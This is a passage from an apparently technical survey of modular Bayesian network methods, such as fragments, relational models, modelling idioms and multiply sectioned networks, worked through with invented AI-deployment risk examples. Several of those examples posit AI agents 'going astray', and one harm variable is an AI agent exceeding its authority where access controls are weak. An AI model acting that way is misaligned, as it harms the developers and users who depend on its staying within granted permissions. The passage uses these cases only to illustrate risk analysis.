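The last condition is the most restrictive. Suppose the behaviour of any AI agent in a deployment can cause an incident. *Incident* has an attribute for the deployment but none for an agent. The software therefore cannot determine which agents to include, or how many, when it reaches the parents of *Incident*.

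### Multi-entity Bayesian networks

Multi-entity Bayesian networks extend fragments to cases where the number of entities isn't known in advance. Da Costa and Laskey explain them with an example from the television series *Star Trek* in *Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Without Multi-Tears*. A network for one approaching starship is useless if four approach. A separate network for each number doesn't help either, because the captain can't know in advance which one to use.

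Each fragment in these networks has context conditions that determine which entities can fill its placeholders. *Human-aided Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks Learning from Relational Data* (2018) describes a fragment in which the threat to a region depends on the types of vehicles there. The fragment applies to a vehicle only if that vehicle is in the region at the given time. A fragment's probability rule must also work for any number of parents. In Laskey's example of a machine with several drive belts, the probability that the engine overheats depends on how many belts are intact and how many are broken.

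For the AI deployment, an analyst could write two fragments. In the first, *Astray* means that a given agent takes a harmful action. Its input is *Flaw*, which means that an AI model has a certain weakness, and the context condition is that the agent runs on that model. In the second fragment, the parents of *Incident* are the *Astray* variables of all agents in the deployment, and an incident occurs if at least one agent goes astray. Suppose the probability of a flaw is 0.1. If there is a flaw, each agent independently goes astray with probability 0.1, and otherwise none does.

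Each agent then has a probability of 0.01 of going astray. With 3 agents on the same model, the probability of an incident is 0.027, and with 100 agents it is 0.100. An analyst who treated the 100 agents as independent would get 0.634. Ignoring the shared cause here greatly overstates the probability of an incident. It also hides that incidents would cluster, since a flaw would cause about ten of the 100 agents to go astray.

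The analyst may not know how many agents there are. If 3 and 100 are equally likely, the probability of an incident is 0.064. Observing an incident would raise the probability that there are 100 agents from 0.5 to 0.79. To represent uncertainty about the number, Laskey and colleagues add a value, written as an asterisk, that means "not relevant to query". The network contains 100 possible agents, and if the deployment has only 3, the variables of the other 97 take this value. Da Costa and Laskey also describe a variable for whether a suspected object exists, such as a starship that may be only a false sensor reading.

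These networks include the operators of first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some", so unlike Koller and Pfeffer's classes, they can also represent a condition on a group of objects. Laskey proves that a set of fragments has a joint probability distribution consistent with all its local distributions if it meets certain conditions, mainly that no variable influences itself, that chains of causes are finite, and that each variable has one home fragment. This result is similar to the one Koller and Pfeffer proved for classes, and it extends to models with infinitely many variables.

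Computation is a serious obstacle when nobody knows which object produced which observation. Laskey and colleagues consider five military companies with about 80 vehicles, which might generate 90 reports. There are over 2.5 million ways to choose four reports that could describe one platoon. Requiring the vehicles to be close together reduces this to 210 choices for a cluster of ten vehicles, but several hundred possibilities per set of reports are still too many to represent. Their software uses rules of thumb to pick out promising explanations before it builds the network. At the time, it included only one explanation for each uncertain association, plus the possibility of a false alarm. An investigator with activity logs that don't identify the agent responsible would face the same difficulty, and would usually have no distances to narrow the choice.

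### Probabilistic relational models

Probabilistic relational models address the same problem by starting from a database. A company might keep tables of its agents, its deployments and the AI models it uses, with each agent's entry referring to a deployment and an AI model. The analyst writes a probability model for each type of entry. For example, *Astray* depends on the flaw in the agent's AI model, and *Incident* depends on whether any of the deployment's agents has gone astray. Software applies these definitions to every entry in the tables, so adding an agent to the database also adds it to the risk model.

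In *Probabilistic Frame-Based Systems*, Koller and Pfeffer (1998) describe an early language of this kind. It can represent uncertainty about which objects exist and how they are related, which their classes of the year before could not. As with classes, the software answers queries by translating the model into an ordinary Bayesian network. Da Costa and Laskey note that relational models cannot express every statement of first-order logic. These models also have limited ways to define a variable in terms of other instances of itself, as when a belt's condition today depends on its condition yesterday. A database of agents may need neither ability, and its tables are familiar to many people who don't know formal logic.

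### What this flexibility costs

If a team discovers a new way to cause a breach in a model built from classes, someone must revise the table for *Breach* and possibly the interface of its class. In a library that uses noisy-OR across fragments, the team can write a new fragment with one additional strength, without changing the existing ones. This is convenient when the subject changes quickly, but it also means the duplicate phishing estimate could enter the model unnoticed.

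A model built from classes is easier to inspect than one built from fragments, because flattening the classes produces one complete graph that reviewers can study before running any query. A library of fragments has no such graph, and the full network may be infinite if the number of objects is unlimited. Reviewers can read the fragments and examine networks for sample queries, but each query may produce a different graph. If an arc is missing, the modelers may have judged that there was no influence, or the software may have removed the variable as irrelevant to the query. In multi-entity networks, reviewers may also have to read formulas or program code instead of probability tables.

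An uncertain number of objects doesn't always justify these difficulties. In the AI deployment, the analyst could add an ordinary node for the number of agents, with the states 3 and 100. The table for *Incident* would then have four rows, with an incident probability of 0.271 for a flawed model with 3 agents, almost 1 for a flawed model with 100, and 0 without a flaw. This version fits easily into a class and gives the same overall probability, 0.064. But the analyst could no longer enter evidence that one particular agent had behaved properly, or connect another agent to a different AI model. Fragments and relational models are worth the difficulty when such details matter, or when nobody can put a sensible upper limit on the number of agents.

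## Which recurring patterns of reasoning help to build a submodel?

Classes and fragments let a modeller connect submodels, but they don't determine what graph to draw inside each one. An expert may know that a test result is related to an AI model's abilities and the testers' skill, but not which way the arcs should run. Neil, Fenton and Nielson noticed that experts on different subjects reasoned in the same few ways and had trouble at the same points. They drew a standard graph for each way of reasoning and called each graph an idiom.

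An idiom has nodes and arcs but no probabilities. Once the modeller renames the nodes to suit the problem and adds probability tables, the result can serve as a class in an object-oriented network. Neil and colleagues argue that idioms carry more meaning than fragments. A fragment may be any set of variables that an expert considers worth grouping, so its author has to work out from scratch how the variables relate.

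### Matching a problem to an idiom

To choose an idiom, the modeller first lists the things that matter, such as an AI model and a team of testers, with the relevant attributes of each. The modeller then groups related attributes and uses a flowchart to help identify the kind of reasoning that connects the attributes in each group.

| Idiom | What connects the nodes | Example question about AI risk |
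|---|---|---|
| Cause-consequence | A process turns inputs into outputs | Will criminals with this AI model produce a working exploit? |
| Measurement | One node is an estimate of another | Does a negative test mean that the model lacks the ability? |
| Definition/synthesis | Some nodes define or summarise another | What makes a test a good one? |
| Induction | Past cases inform a forecast about a new one | How often will the next AI agent break in? |
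| Reconciliation | Two submodels describe the same attribute | What if a model's training and its component skills suggest different abilities? |

The first choice of pattern may be wrong. If an expert can't supply the probabilities, the problem may be the graph, and Neil and colleagues expect modellers to move back and forth between the graph and the probability tables. The AI examples that follow, including their numbers, are invented.

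### Cause and consequence

The cause-consequence idiom has an arc from an input to an output. The process that turns the input into the output has no node, because the output's probability table describes it. In one of Neil and colleagues' examples, the difficulty of a programming problem and the quality of the software supplier both influence how often the software fails. These are two cause-consequence idioms that share an output.

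For a cyberattack, the inputs might be *Capable model* and *Attacker skill*, and the output *Working exploit*. The arcs run from the inputs to the output because the inputs occur no later than the output and changing them would change it. The arcs keep this direction even though an investigator will often reason from a clever exploit back to a skilled attacker.

### Measurement

In the measurement idiom, the true value of an attribute and the accuracy of the measurement are both parents of the estimated value. In software testing, a standard example, testers may find few defects because the program is good or because they tested it poorly.

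A test for a dangerous AI capability has the same structure. *Capability* means that the model can do the dangerous task, and *Well conducted* means that the testers did their work properly. Both are parents of *Test result*. The prior probability of the capability is 0.3, and the probability that the test is well conducted is 0.7.

| Capability exists | Test well conducted | Probability of a positive result |
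|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | no | 0.40 |
| no | yes or no | 0.05 |

Suppose the result is negative. A model with the capability would get this result with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215, and a model without it would do so with probability 0.95. The probability that the capability exists is therefore:

0.3 × 0.215 / (0.3 × 0.215 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.088

The probability is 2.2% if the analyst knows that the test was well conducted and 21% if the analyst knows that it wasn't. A report that gives only the negative result leaves out information that can change the probability almost tenfold.

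The network can also revise the probability that the negative test was well conducted. This probability was 0.70 before the test, and it falls to 0.16 if criminals later use the model to do the dangerous task, since the capability must then have existed. An analyst who had entered 8.8% directly, without a node for the quality of the test, could not draw this conclusion.

### Definition and synthesis

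The definition/synthesis idiom describes how a summary node, such as *well conducted*, depends on its components. Each component has an arc to the summary node. The relation may be exact, as when speed is distance divided by time, or uncertain. Unlike the arcs in the cause-consequence idiom, these arcs have no causal meaning.

The analyst could replace *Well conducted* with *Test quality*, defined by *Elicitation effort* (how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities) and *Task realism* (how closely the tasks resemble a real attack). This summary node would also allow divorcing, which splits a large probability table into smaller ones.

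If *Test result*, *Capability* and the two components have four states each, a direct table for the result has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 entries. With a four-state *Test quality* node in between, the result depends only on capability and quality, which takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 entries. The table for quality, given effort and realism, takes another 64. The total is 128, half the original number. (Neil and colleagues print the total as 64, which is the size of each table.)

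Divorcing loses nothing if effort and realism affect the result only through test quality. In symbols, the original table must satisfy:

P(result | capability, effort, realism) = sum over q of P(result | capability, q) × P(q | effort, realism)

where q runs over the states of test quality. The simplest case is a fixed rule that assigns each of the 16 combinations of effort and realism to one of the four quality states. All combinations assigned to the same state must then give the same probabilities for the result, whatever the model's capability. Neil and colleagues call such combinations exchangeable. In their own example, it must not matter whether testing was poor because the testers were incompetent or because the product was very complex.

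This condition can easily fail. Suppose an analyst also counts a test as poor if its questions have leaked into the model's training data. Leakage lets an incapable model pass, whereas a lazy test misses capabilities. If a lazy test has the error rates of the badly conducted test above, a positive result raises the probability of the capability from 0.30 to 0.77. If a capable model passes a leaked test with probability 0.95 and an incapable one with probability 0.50, a positive result raises it only to 0.45. The network could not distinguish these cases with a single state called "poor", so leakage needs its own arc to the result.

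### Induction

One source for the probability of 0.7 for a well-conducted test is the testers' past record. The induction idiom describes how past cases support a forecast. A node for the population, such as the overall rate of success, has an arc to each past observation and to the forecast. Another node, for differences in context, also has an arc to the forecast.

The population part assumes that past cases are exchangeable, meaning that none is special and their order doesn't matter. Suppose a company has run 100 trial break-ins with earlier AI agents and one succeeded. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate for another trial of the same kind is (1 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 2%. But the next trial will use a newer agent, so the context node has to represent how relevant the old trials are to it.

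Neil and colleagues suggest that the forecast could be a uniform distribution, representing ignorance, if the old and new contexts are very different. This is risky for rare events, because a uniform distribution over "success" and "failure" gives success a probability of 0.5. An analyst who thought the old trials were equally likely to be fully relevant or completely irrelevant would forecast a 26% chance of success, nearly all of it from the uniform distribution. Neil and colleagues also allow a shift in the expected rate, for example when the analyst expects a new generation of products to be better. For AI agents, an explicit estimate of that shift seems preferable, because a reviewer can at least dispute it.

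If an expert knows the past rate but has no database, the modeller can use a shorter version with only three nodes, for the past rate, its similarity to the new case and the forecast. Most models don't need even these nodes, because the modeller can put the learned probability directly in another node's table, although someone must then recalculate it when new cases arrive.

### Reconciliation

Sometimes a modeller has two reasonable submodels of the same thing. One might predict an AI model's capability from the computing power and data used to train it, following the cause-consequence idiom. The other might define the capability by component skills, such as finding software flaws and avoiding detection. A single probability table for *Capability* with all of these as parents would mix causes with parts of a definition, and an expert would find it very hard to fill in.

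The reconciliation idiom keeps a separate *Capability* node in each submodel and connects both nodes to a yes/no node for whether the two are equal. The modeller sets this node to "yes", which lets evidence flow from one submodel to the other.

Forcing the submodels to agree multiplies their distributions and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(x | the submodels agree) = PA(x) × PB(x) / sum over all states y of PA(y) × PB(y)

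If two submodels each give the capability a probability of 0.7, the products are 0.49 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no". The combined probability is 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845, which is closer to certainty than either estimate, even though the two estimates are identical.

The higher figure is correct if the submodels rest on independent evidence and both started from a probability of 0.5. If both rest on the same evidence, such as one developer's report, the answer should have stayed at 0.7. The multiplication also counts the starting probabilities twice, so two submodels that start at 0.3 and have no evidence give 0.155 when a modeller forces them to agree. The modeller should therefore list what each submodel's number is based on before using this idiom in a risk model.

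The combined answer can also hide strong disagreement. If one submodel gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the combined answer is 0.5, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. But the probability of agreement was only 0.02 before the modeller forced them to agree, so at least one submodel is probably wrong. Neil and colleagues warn that contradictory evidence cannot be reconciled. The modeller can easily notice such a contradiction by checking the probability of agreement before forcing it.

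A modeller can often avoid reconciliation by treating the component skills as measurements of the capability. The arcs then run from *Capability* to the skills, and the single *Capability* node has one starting probability. The modeller can also keep both submodels and average their answers, so that two estimates of 0.7 give 0.7. *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging* (Neil, Fenton and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing and averaging models of opposing arguments in court, because a single combined model assumes that the arguments don't contradict each other. Separate teams with overlapping models face a similar choice.

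Fenton and Neil's 2018 textbook drops reconciliation from the standard idioms, leaving four, according to *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development* (Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues, 2020).

### Idioms for law, medicine and product safety

General idioms leave much for a specialist to decide, so researchers have written more specific ones. In law, *Idioms for Legal Reasoning* (Lagnado, 2021) uses a few patterns to cover a wide range of questions about evidence and suggests them as a training tool.

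A judge also has to decide whether the events, if they happened, amount to a particular crime. *Building a Stronger Case*, by van Leeuwen, Verbrugge and colleagues, presents idioms for legal definitions, based on Dutch law. The *Murder* node has three parents, for intent, premeditation and killing, and is true only if all three are true. The networks have one layer for what may have happened, another for the evidence and a third for these legal facts. A low probability of murder can therefore arise because the evidence is weak or because the story contains nothing that counts as, say, premeditation, and these two problems call for different work.

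Van Leeuwen and colleagues apply this to a real shooting whose main witness first said the suspect was at the scene and later said he had seen nobody else there. With only the first statement, the network gives murder a probability of 0.88 and complicity in murder 0.12. Adding the second statement changes these to 0.59 and 0.41. The study is a proof of concept, since they chose the probabilities themselves and no legal expert supplied the idioms. But AI risk models also contain terms that depend on a rule, such as "serious incident", and such a layer would separate doubts about what happened from doubts about what the rule covers.

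Kyrimi and colleagues propose ten medical idioms. The modeller first classifies each variable by its role, such as condition, symptom, risk factor or treatment, and then follows a flowchart to the idiom that connects those roles. Several are special cases of the general idioms. For instance, the manifestation idiom models symptoms and medical tests as measurements of a hidden condition.

An extension of the manifestation idiom adds a node for the reliability of whoever reports a symptom. Several symptoms can share this node, because a patient who exaggerates one may exaggerate others. AI tests can also share a source of error. Suppose one team runs the capability test twice and gets two negative results. The probability of the capability would fall to 2.1% if whether each test was conducted well were independent of the other, but only to 5.0% if the team conducts either both tests well or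 both badly.

Unlike the original five idioms, the treatment idiom lets the modeller distinguish observing an action from deciding to take it. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment helps. To calculate the treatment's effect, the modeller removes the arcs that lead into the treatment node, so that the decision to treat no longer depends on the patient's condition.

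Security measures need the same care. Suppose half of all companies are frequent targets, and monitoring teams protect 80% of these but only 20% of the others. Monitoring cuts the probability of a breach from 0.50 to 0.30 for frequent targets and from 0.10 to 0.05 for the rest. Monitored companies are still more likely to suffer a breach than unmonitored ones, 0.25 compared with 0.18, because most of them are frequent targets. Once the arc into *Monitoring* is removed, the model gives a breach probability of 0.175 if every company has monitoring and 0.30 if none does. An analyst who read the difference between 0.25 and 0.18 as the effect of monitoring would wrongly advise companies to abandon it.

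Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2022) introduce patterns for consumer products in *Product safety idioms*. They consider these sufficient to build full risk models for a wide range of products, even with little or no test data. Experts must still supply the missing numbers.

### Adding signs to the graph

Two modellers can use the same idiom and get opposite behaviour, because an idiom doesn't specify the probabilities. Onnes, Dastani and colleagues show this in *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints*, using a medical idiom in which two conditions share a symptom. According to the idiom's written description, learning that the patient has one condition should make the other less likely, since the first already explains the symptom. This pattern, called explaining away, also appeared in the breach example.

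Onnes and colleagues fill in the idiom twice for lung cancer, coronary artery disease and chest pain. Both versions use prior probabilities of 0.20 for lung cancer and 0.25 for coronary artery disease.

| Lung cancer | Artery disease | Chest pain, version 1 | Chest pain, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| yes | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| no | no | 0.30 | 0.10 |

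In both versions, each disease makes chest pain more likely. In version 2, chest pain raises the probability of artery disease to 0.52, and learning of lung cancer lowers it to 0.29, which matches the description. In version 1, chest pain raises it to 0.30, and learning of lung cancer raises it further to 0.35.

Their remedy, published in 2024, is to make constraints on the probabilities part of the idiom, alongside the graph and the written description. A plus sign on an arc means that the parent never makes the child less likely, whatever the states of the other parents. A minus sign between two independent causes, a and b, of an effect c requires explaining away when c occurs:

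P(c | a, b) × P(c | neither) ≤ P(c | only a) × P(c | only b)

Version 2 passes, since 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 is less than 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Version 1 fails, since 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 is more than 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175.

Signs are easier for experts to supply than numbers, and software can check a finished table against them. But an expert has to choose the right sign. If criminals need both a stolen password and an exploit, finding the password makes the exploit more likely once a breach has occurred. If the expert had copied a minus sign from a library, the software would reject the correct table. Some arcs have no fixed sign. For example, a tool that ranks security alerts might help a fully staffed team but mislead an overworked one.

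The constraints also need to be rechecked when submodels are joined. Onnes and colleagues want them to still hold afterwards, but their formula for explaining away only covers an effect with two parents, and connecting another submodel may add a third. Their examples use yes/no variables, and they leave variables with more states to future work.

The variation idiom, which Vlek and colleagues introduced for criminal cases, uses absolute constraints to represent competing versions of an event. In the earlier example of a criminal group that uses one of two AI models, a node for "the group uses one of these models" would have an arc to a yes/no node for each model, and the first model's node would have an arc to the second's. Probabilities of 0 and 1 ensure that exactly one model is in use if the general statement is true, and neither if it is false. The modeller still supplies the probability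 that the model in use is the first rather than the second.

### The evidence for idioms

Neil and colleagues call their five idioms "complete" for software assessment because they could use them to build every network they had met in that field, but they make no such claim for other fields. A year earlier, SERENE Partners' *The SERENE Method Manual* (1999), written for the European safety project in which the idioms took shape, described them more cautiously as the basis for most networks used in safety assessment.

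Even the stronger claim is little evidence of how useful the idioms are, because the cause-consequence idiom can be as small as a single arc. Together with the definition idiom for non-causal arcs, it could cover almost any graph, including a bad one. It matters more whether modellers who use idioms finish sooner, make fewer mistakes or draw more similar graphs than modellers who don't.

Neil and colleagues report that, in their experience, idioms made development faster and the networks better, and that relative beginners could build realistic graphs with idioms and classes. Their judgements are informed by building many networks, but they did not compare their projects with similar ones that used no idioms. The multi-part safety network they assembled from idioms also lacks such a comparison.

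Kyrimi and colleagues tested their medical idioms against existing networks. The manifestation idiom exposed an error in a head-injury network that other researchers had learned from data, in which the result of a brain scan was a cause of the patient's outcome rather than the reverse. The idioms also fitted a corrected head-injury graph and a network for predicting a blood-clotting disorder, but a good fit was likely because Kyrimi and colleagues cite the publications behind both among the work that inspired the idioms. They also report, from experience in their own project, that idioms helped clinicians understand and review graphs. They leave comparison with other methods to future work.

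Modellers using medical idioms may be less likely to agree than the flowchart suggests. Kyrimi and colleagues note that obesity may be a risk factor in a heart clinic and the condition under study elsewhere, and that a broken bone can be both a sign of one injury and a risk factor for bleeding. They expect each variable to have a single role in most specific problems, but two modellers could still classify variables differently and build different graphs.

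Experiments on how people build networks are feasible. *BARD* (Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that guides groups with little training through building a Bayesian network, using Delphi, a procedure in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds after seeing one another's. It reports empirical studies in which the method improved group reasoning. The method combines software, guidance and group work, so the improvement can't be credited to idioms. Researchers could test idioms directly by giving several teams the same description of a risk pathway, providing idioms to half of them, and comparing the hours they spend and the arcs on which they disagree.

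## When does joining submodels give the right answer at a bearable computing cost?

Two correct submodels can still give a wrong answer when joined if something influences both of them and the link between them leaves it out. A small example with invented numbers shows which results go wrong and by how much.

An AI developer may have weak access controls, meaning that it doesn't properly limit who can use its systems or what its AI agents can do there. The probability of weak controls is 0.2. One team writes a submodel for harm A, misuse by outsiders, and another team writes one for harm B, an agent exceeding its authority. Weak controls raise the probability of A from 0.05 to 0.30 and the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.40. Given the state of the controls, A and B are independent. The model therefore gives:

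P(A) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

P(B) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12

P(A and B) = 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.026

The first two results are marginal probabilities, each describing one variable on its own. If the teams exchange only these two numbers, whoever combines them can only multiply them, which gives a probability of 0.012 for both harms occurring.

| | Submodels joined through the controls | Marginals only |
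|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of B | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of both | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Probability of at least one | 0.194 | 0.208 |
| Probability of B after observing A | 0.26 | 0.12 |

In the last row, observing misuse by outsiders raises the probability of weak controls from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability of B should then rise to 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. With marginals only, it stays at 0.12 because nothing connects the two submodels.

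### Expected losses and extreme losses

If each harm costs 1 billion dollars, the expected loss is 0.22 billion in both columns, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the parts depend on each other. But the chance of losing 2 billion is 2.6% in the joined model and only 1.2% with marginals. Using marginals also overstates the chance of any loss, so losses look more frequent and less severe than they are.

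Separate marginals are sure to give even the right expected loss only if the costs add up and no new evidence bears on more than one submodel. If both harms together cost 3 billion, perhaps because the developer can't contain one while dealing with the other, the expected loss is 0.246 billion in the joined model but 0.232 billion with marginals. If the costs do add up but harm A has already occurred, the expected total is 1.26 billion in the joined model, but separate submodels still give 1.12 billion.

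The error in the extremes grows with the number of pathways. With ten harms that all have the same probabilities as B, the expected number of harms is 1.2 whether or not the model includes their shared controls. The probability of five or more is 0.073 if they share the controls and 0.0037 if an analyst treats them as independent, a twentyfold difference. Ten separate submodels would therefore be adequate for budgeting for average losses, but not for deciding how much money to hold in reserve for a very bad year.

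### What a link has to carry

Koller and Pfeffer worked out which variables a submodel must share with the rest of an object-oriented network. A submodel imports variables that are defined outside it but used inside it, and exports variables that are defined inside it but used outside it. According to their lemma 3.5, once the values of these variables are known, everything else in the submodel is independent of the rest of the network.

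The proof uses d-separation. Any path from the inside of a submodel to the outside crosses the boundary along some arc. The node where that arc starts is exported if the arc points outwards and imported if it points inwards. Because the arc points away from this node, the node isn't a common effect on the path, so knowing its value blocks the path.

The submodel for harm A imports the state of the controls and exports A. It might also contain encapsulated nodes for stolen passwords and the outsiders' skill. Once the analyst knows the state of the controls and whether A occurred, learning more about stolen passwords can't change the probability of B. The link therefore needs to carry only the probability of A given the state of the controls, which is 0.30 if they are weak and 0.05 if they aren't. The outer model combines this with the matching table for B and gets 0.026. It can also use evidence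 about A to update the probability that the controls are weak, and therefore the probability of B.

The lemma is about the graph, so it gives no protection against a shared cause that neither team has included.

Langevin and Valtorta (2008) point out in *Probabilistic Multiagent Systems and the Rumor Problem* that passing marginals instead can lose the dependence in two ways. First, one submodel may contain both A and B but send their probabilities separately. Sending the joint distribution, which gives a probability for each combination of A and B, solves this. Second, two submodels may each send one variable to a third, as in the access-controls example. Neither sender has the joint distribution, so the receiver must also get the shared cause or supply the dependence itself.

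When the receiver already has some information about the dependence, Langevin and Valtorta recommend compromising by choosing, of the joint distributions that match the new marginals, the one closest to the old distribution. In their example, someone has surveyed people's ages and education levels and then receives accurate census figures for each variable separately. Multiplying the census figures would discard what the survey showed about how age and education are related.

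This works fairly well in the access-controls example. Suppose outsiders become more skilled, which doubles the probability of A to 0.60 with weak controls and 0.10 otherwise. The marginal probability of A rises to 0.20, and the correct probability that both harms occur is 0.052. Adjusting the receiver's old joint distribution to the new marginals gives 0.047, while multiplying the marginals gives 0.024.

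A submodel can also receive the same evidence twice. An audit finding might multiply the odds that controls are weak by four, which raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If both harm teams pass this finding to a third team, and that team treats the two reports as independent findings, the probability rises to 0.8. Langevin and Valtorta call this the rumor problem. It arises when a message can reach the same submodel by more than one route. One way to prevent it is to arrange the submodels in a tree, which has only one route between any two of them.

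### Multiply sectioned networks

A multiply sectioned Bayesian network is a large network divided into overlapping subnetworks arranged in such a tree. Yang Xiang, David Poole and Michael Beddoes developed it in the early 1990s for expert systems in which users concentrate on one part of a subject at a time. Neighbouring subnetworks share a set of variables. *Exploring Localization in Bayesian Networks for Large Expert Systems* (1992) proves that these variables separate the rest of one subnetwork from the rest of the other. Each subnetwork has its own junction tree (the structure of overlapping groups of variables that software uses for exact calculation). A user can enter evidence and ask questions in one subnetwork and update the others only when they are needed.

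People who design the subnetworks separately may have trouble meeting the conditions for this arrangement. Langevin and Valtorta list several:

- The combined graph must have no cycles.
- If two subnetworks share a variable, every subnetwork on the route between them must contain it too.
- For each shared variable, at least one subnetwork must contain the variable together with all its parents.
- Only one subnetwork may supply the probability table for a shared variable, and somebody has to decide which.

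Software can check whether a design meets the structural conditions, but it doesn't show designers how to meet them. For example, if two teams' submodels each include *Breach* with half of its causes, someone must merge the submodels or redraw the boundary between them.

A model built from classes avoids this work. Koller and Pfeffer prove in theorem 3.6 that any object-oriented network can be converted into a multiply sectioned network with one subnetwork per object. The tree connecting the subnetworks follows the nesting of the objects. In their accident example, the weather and road objects both involve wetness, and information about it passes between them through the accident object that contains both.

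The computing cost follows from this conversion. Theorem 3.7 states that the cost of the whole calculation is proportional to the sum of the costs for the individual objects:

total cost = O(sum over all objects X of c(X))

Here c(X) is the amount of computation required by the junction tree for object X, and O means "at most proportional to". Doubling the number of similar submodels therefore doubles the computation instead of squaring it. If the largest groups in fifty submodels each contain ten yes/no variables, the tables for those groups have about 50 × 1,024 = 51,200 entries in total. The table for a single group of 30 such variables would have over a billion entries.

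The theorem doesn't limit the computation needed for any one object, which still grows exponentially with the size of its largest group. Koller and Pfeffer expected large groups to be rare because a well-designed object should have few simple parts and a small interface. That is reasonable for a car, whose engine affects the rest of the car through a few properties, but less obviously so for an AI risk pathway that shares its AI model, safeguards and attackers with many other pathways.

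### Doing a calculation once for many instances

Classes save computation as well as writing. All instances of a class have the same probability tables, so before any evidence arrives, they also have the same relation between inputs and outputs. The software can calculate this relation for one instance and reuse it for the others. In the earlier *Safeguard* class, for example, it would add up the cases with and without detection once and use the resulting probabilities of *Blocked* for all ten monitoring teams.

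Exact calculation has two phases, one that collects information from the submodels and one that distributes the results back to them. Only the first is the same for every instance, so only its results can be stored and reused. Koller and Pfeffer argue that this can still save more than half the work, because the second phase is unnecessary for any instance whose encapsulated nodes nobody asks about. The software can postpone that phase until a user enters evidence inside an instance or asks a question about it.

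### The SPOOK experiments

In *SPOOK*, Pfeffer, Koller and colleagues (1999) measured how much time this saves. SPOOK was a general program for reasoning about related objects. Its language was richer than Koller and Pfeffer's original classes and could represent, for example, two battalions at the same location or uncertainty about how many vehicles a battery had. They tested the program on judging the location and condition of missile units from intelligence reports.

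Analysts previously used separate networks for different types of unit. A person or a program drew a conclusion from one network and entered it in another as evidence. Pfeffer and colleagues objected that this method has no sound basis in probability theory and can't combine evidence about several units coherently.

Their joined model could combine information from the battalion, the battery, its launchers and the environment, all of which were separate objects. The probability that a missile battery had been hit was 0.06 at first. It rose to 0.44 when they entered evidence that its battalion was under heavy fire, and fell to 0.28 when they added that there were no reports of damaged launchers. It then rose to 0.33 when they added that the surroundings were good for hiding, which helped explain the lack of reports.

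For the speed tests, they modelled a battalion with four batteries, each containing 11 groups of vehicles or other equipment. As the groups grew, the flattened network went from 750 to 5,500 nodes. With four units per group, a query took the following times:

| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Flattened network | 1,292 |
| Object by object, without reuse | 46 |
| Object by object, with reuse | 9 |

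Following the object structure made the calculation 28 times faster, and reusing results made it another five times faster. Pfeffer and colleagues traced the first gain to the junction trees, where the largest group had 18 nodes for the flattened network and 8 for the object-by-object calculation. A better procedure for grouping the nodes might have found equally small groups in the flattened network. Such procedures existed, but most software didn't use them, and they wouldn't have provided the gain from reuse.

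Much of the remaining cost came from counting. A node for the number of damaged vehicles in a group of ten has ten yes/no parents, and therefore 1,024 combinations of parent states. But if the vehicles are interchangeable, only the number damaged matters. The software can add one vehicle at a time:

P(k damaged among m + 1) = (1 − p) × P(k damaged among m) + p × P(k − 1 damaged among m)

where p is the probability of damage to one vehicle, given the conditions they share. With this method, a query took at most 11 seconds even with ten units per group, while the time for the direct method grew exponentially. A risk analyst could count incidents at similar companies in the same way, provided that they are independent given their shared causes.

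The times were measured on 1999 hardware, so their ratios are more informative than the absolute times. Pfeffer and colleagues tested the method on only one subject, a battalion, which suits it unusually well because it has many nearly identical parts with few connections between them. They acknowledged that the advantages might not carry over to other subjects. A model of ten different AI risk pathways would gain much less from reuse.

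### How wide can an interface be?

The width of an interface is the number of variables in it. If the software stores their joint distribution in one table, 5 yes/no variables need 32 entries and 20 need 1,048,576.

A modern computer can handle a table with a million entries, but the interface variables also have to be grouped with other nodes inside each submodel, which multiplies the size again. The size also grows faster when the variables have more states. An interface of 20 variables with four states each would need about 1.1 trillion entries.

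Multiply sectioned networks can reduce the size of the table over an interface by splitting the interface into overlapping parts, called linkages. Xiang (1995), in *Optimization of Inter-Subnet Belief Updating in Multiply Sectioned Bayesian Networks*, gives the example of ten yes/no variables divided into three linkages of five. The three tables have 3 × 32 = 96 entries in total, while a single table would have 1,024. The split is exact if the variables in different linkages are independent given those in the overlap.

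The access controls meet this condition. One linkage contains the controls and A, the other contains the controls and B, and the overlap is the controls:

P(controls, A, B) = P(controls, A) × P(controls, B) / P(controls)

This gives a probability of 0.06 × 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.024 that both harms occur with weak controls and 0.04 × 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.002 that both occur with adequate ones, or 0.026 in total.

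Splitting the interface into one linkage per harm saves nothing when there are two harms. With ten, the linkages have 40 entries in total, while a single table over the controls and all the harms has 2,048. Leaving out the controls and passing only the ten harms would take 1,024 entries, because the harms are dependent once the controls are missing and their full joint distribution is needed. Including a shared cause can therefore make a link smaller as well as more accurate. To benefit from this, the receiving submodel must add up the losses one harm at a time, since a single loss node with ten parents would need a large table again.

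Splitting the interface adds some calculation, because the receiving submodel has to absorb the linkages one at a time and adjust its tables between them. Xiang shows how to reduce this work. In an example with five linkages, an earlier procedure needed 16 transfers between groups of variables before the last linkage. Updating only the group needed next reduced this to 8, and a better order reduced it to 5.

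Splitting helps little when many shared causes are tangled together. The modeller then has to decide which ones to keep. For two harms with a single yes/no shared cause, the contribution of that cause is easy to calculate:

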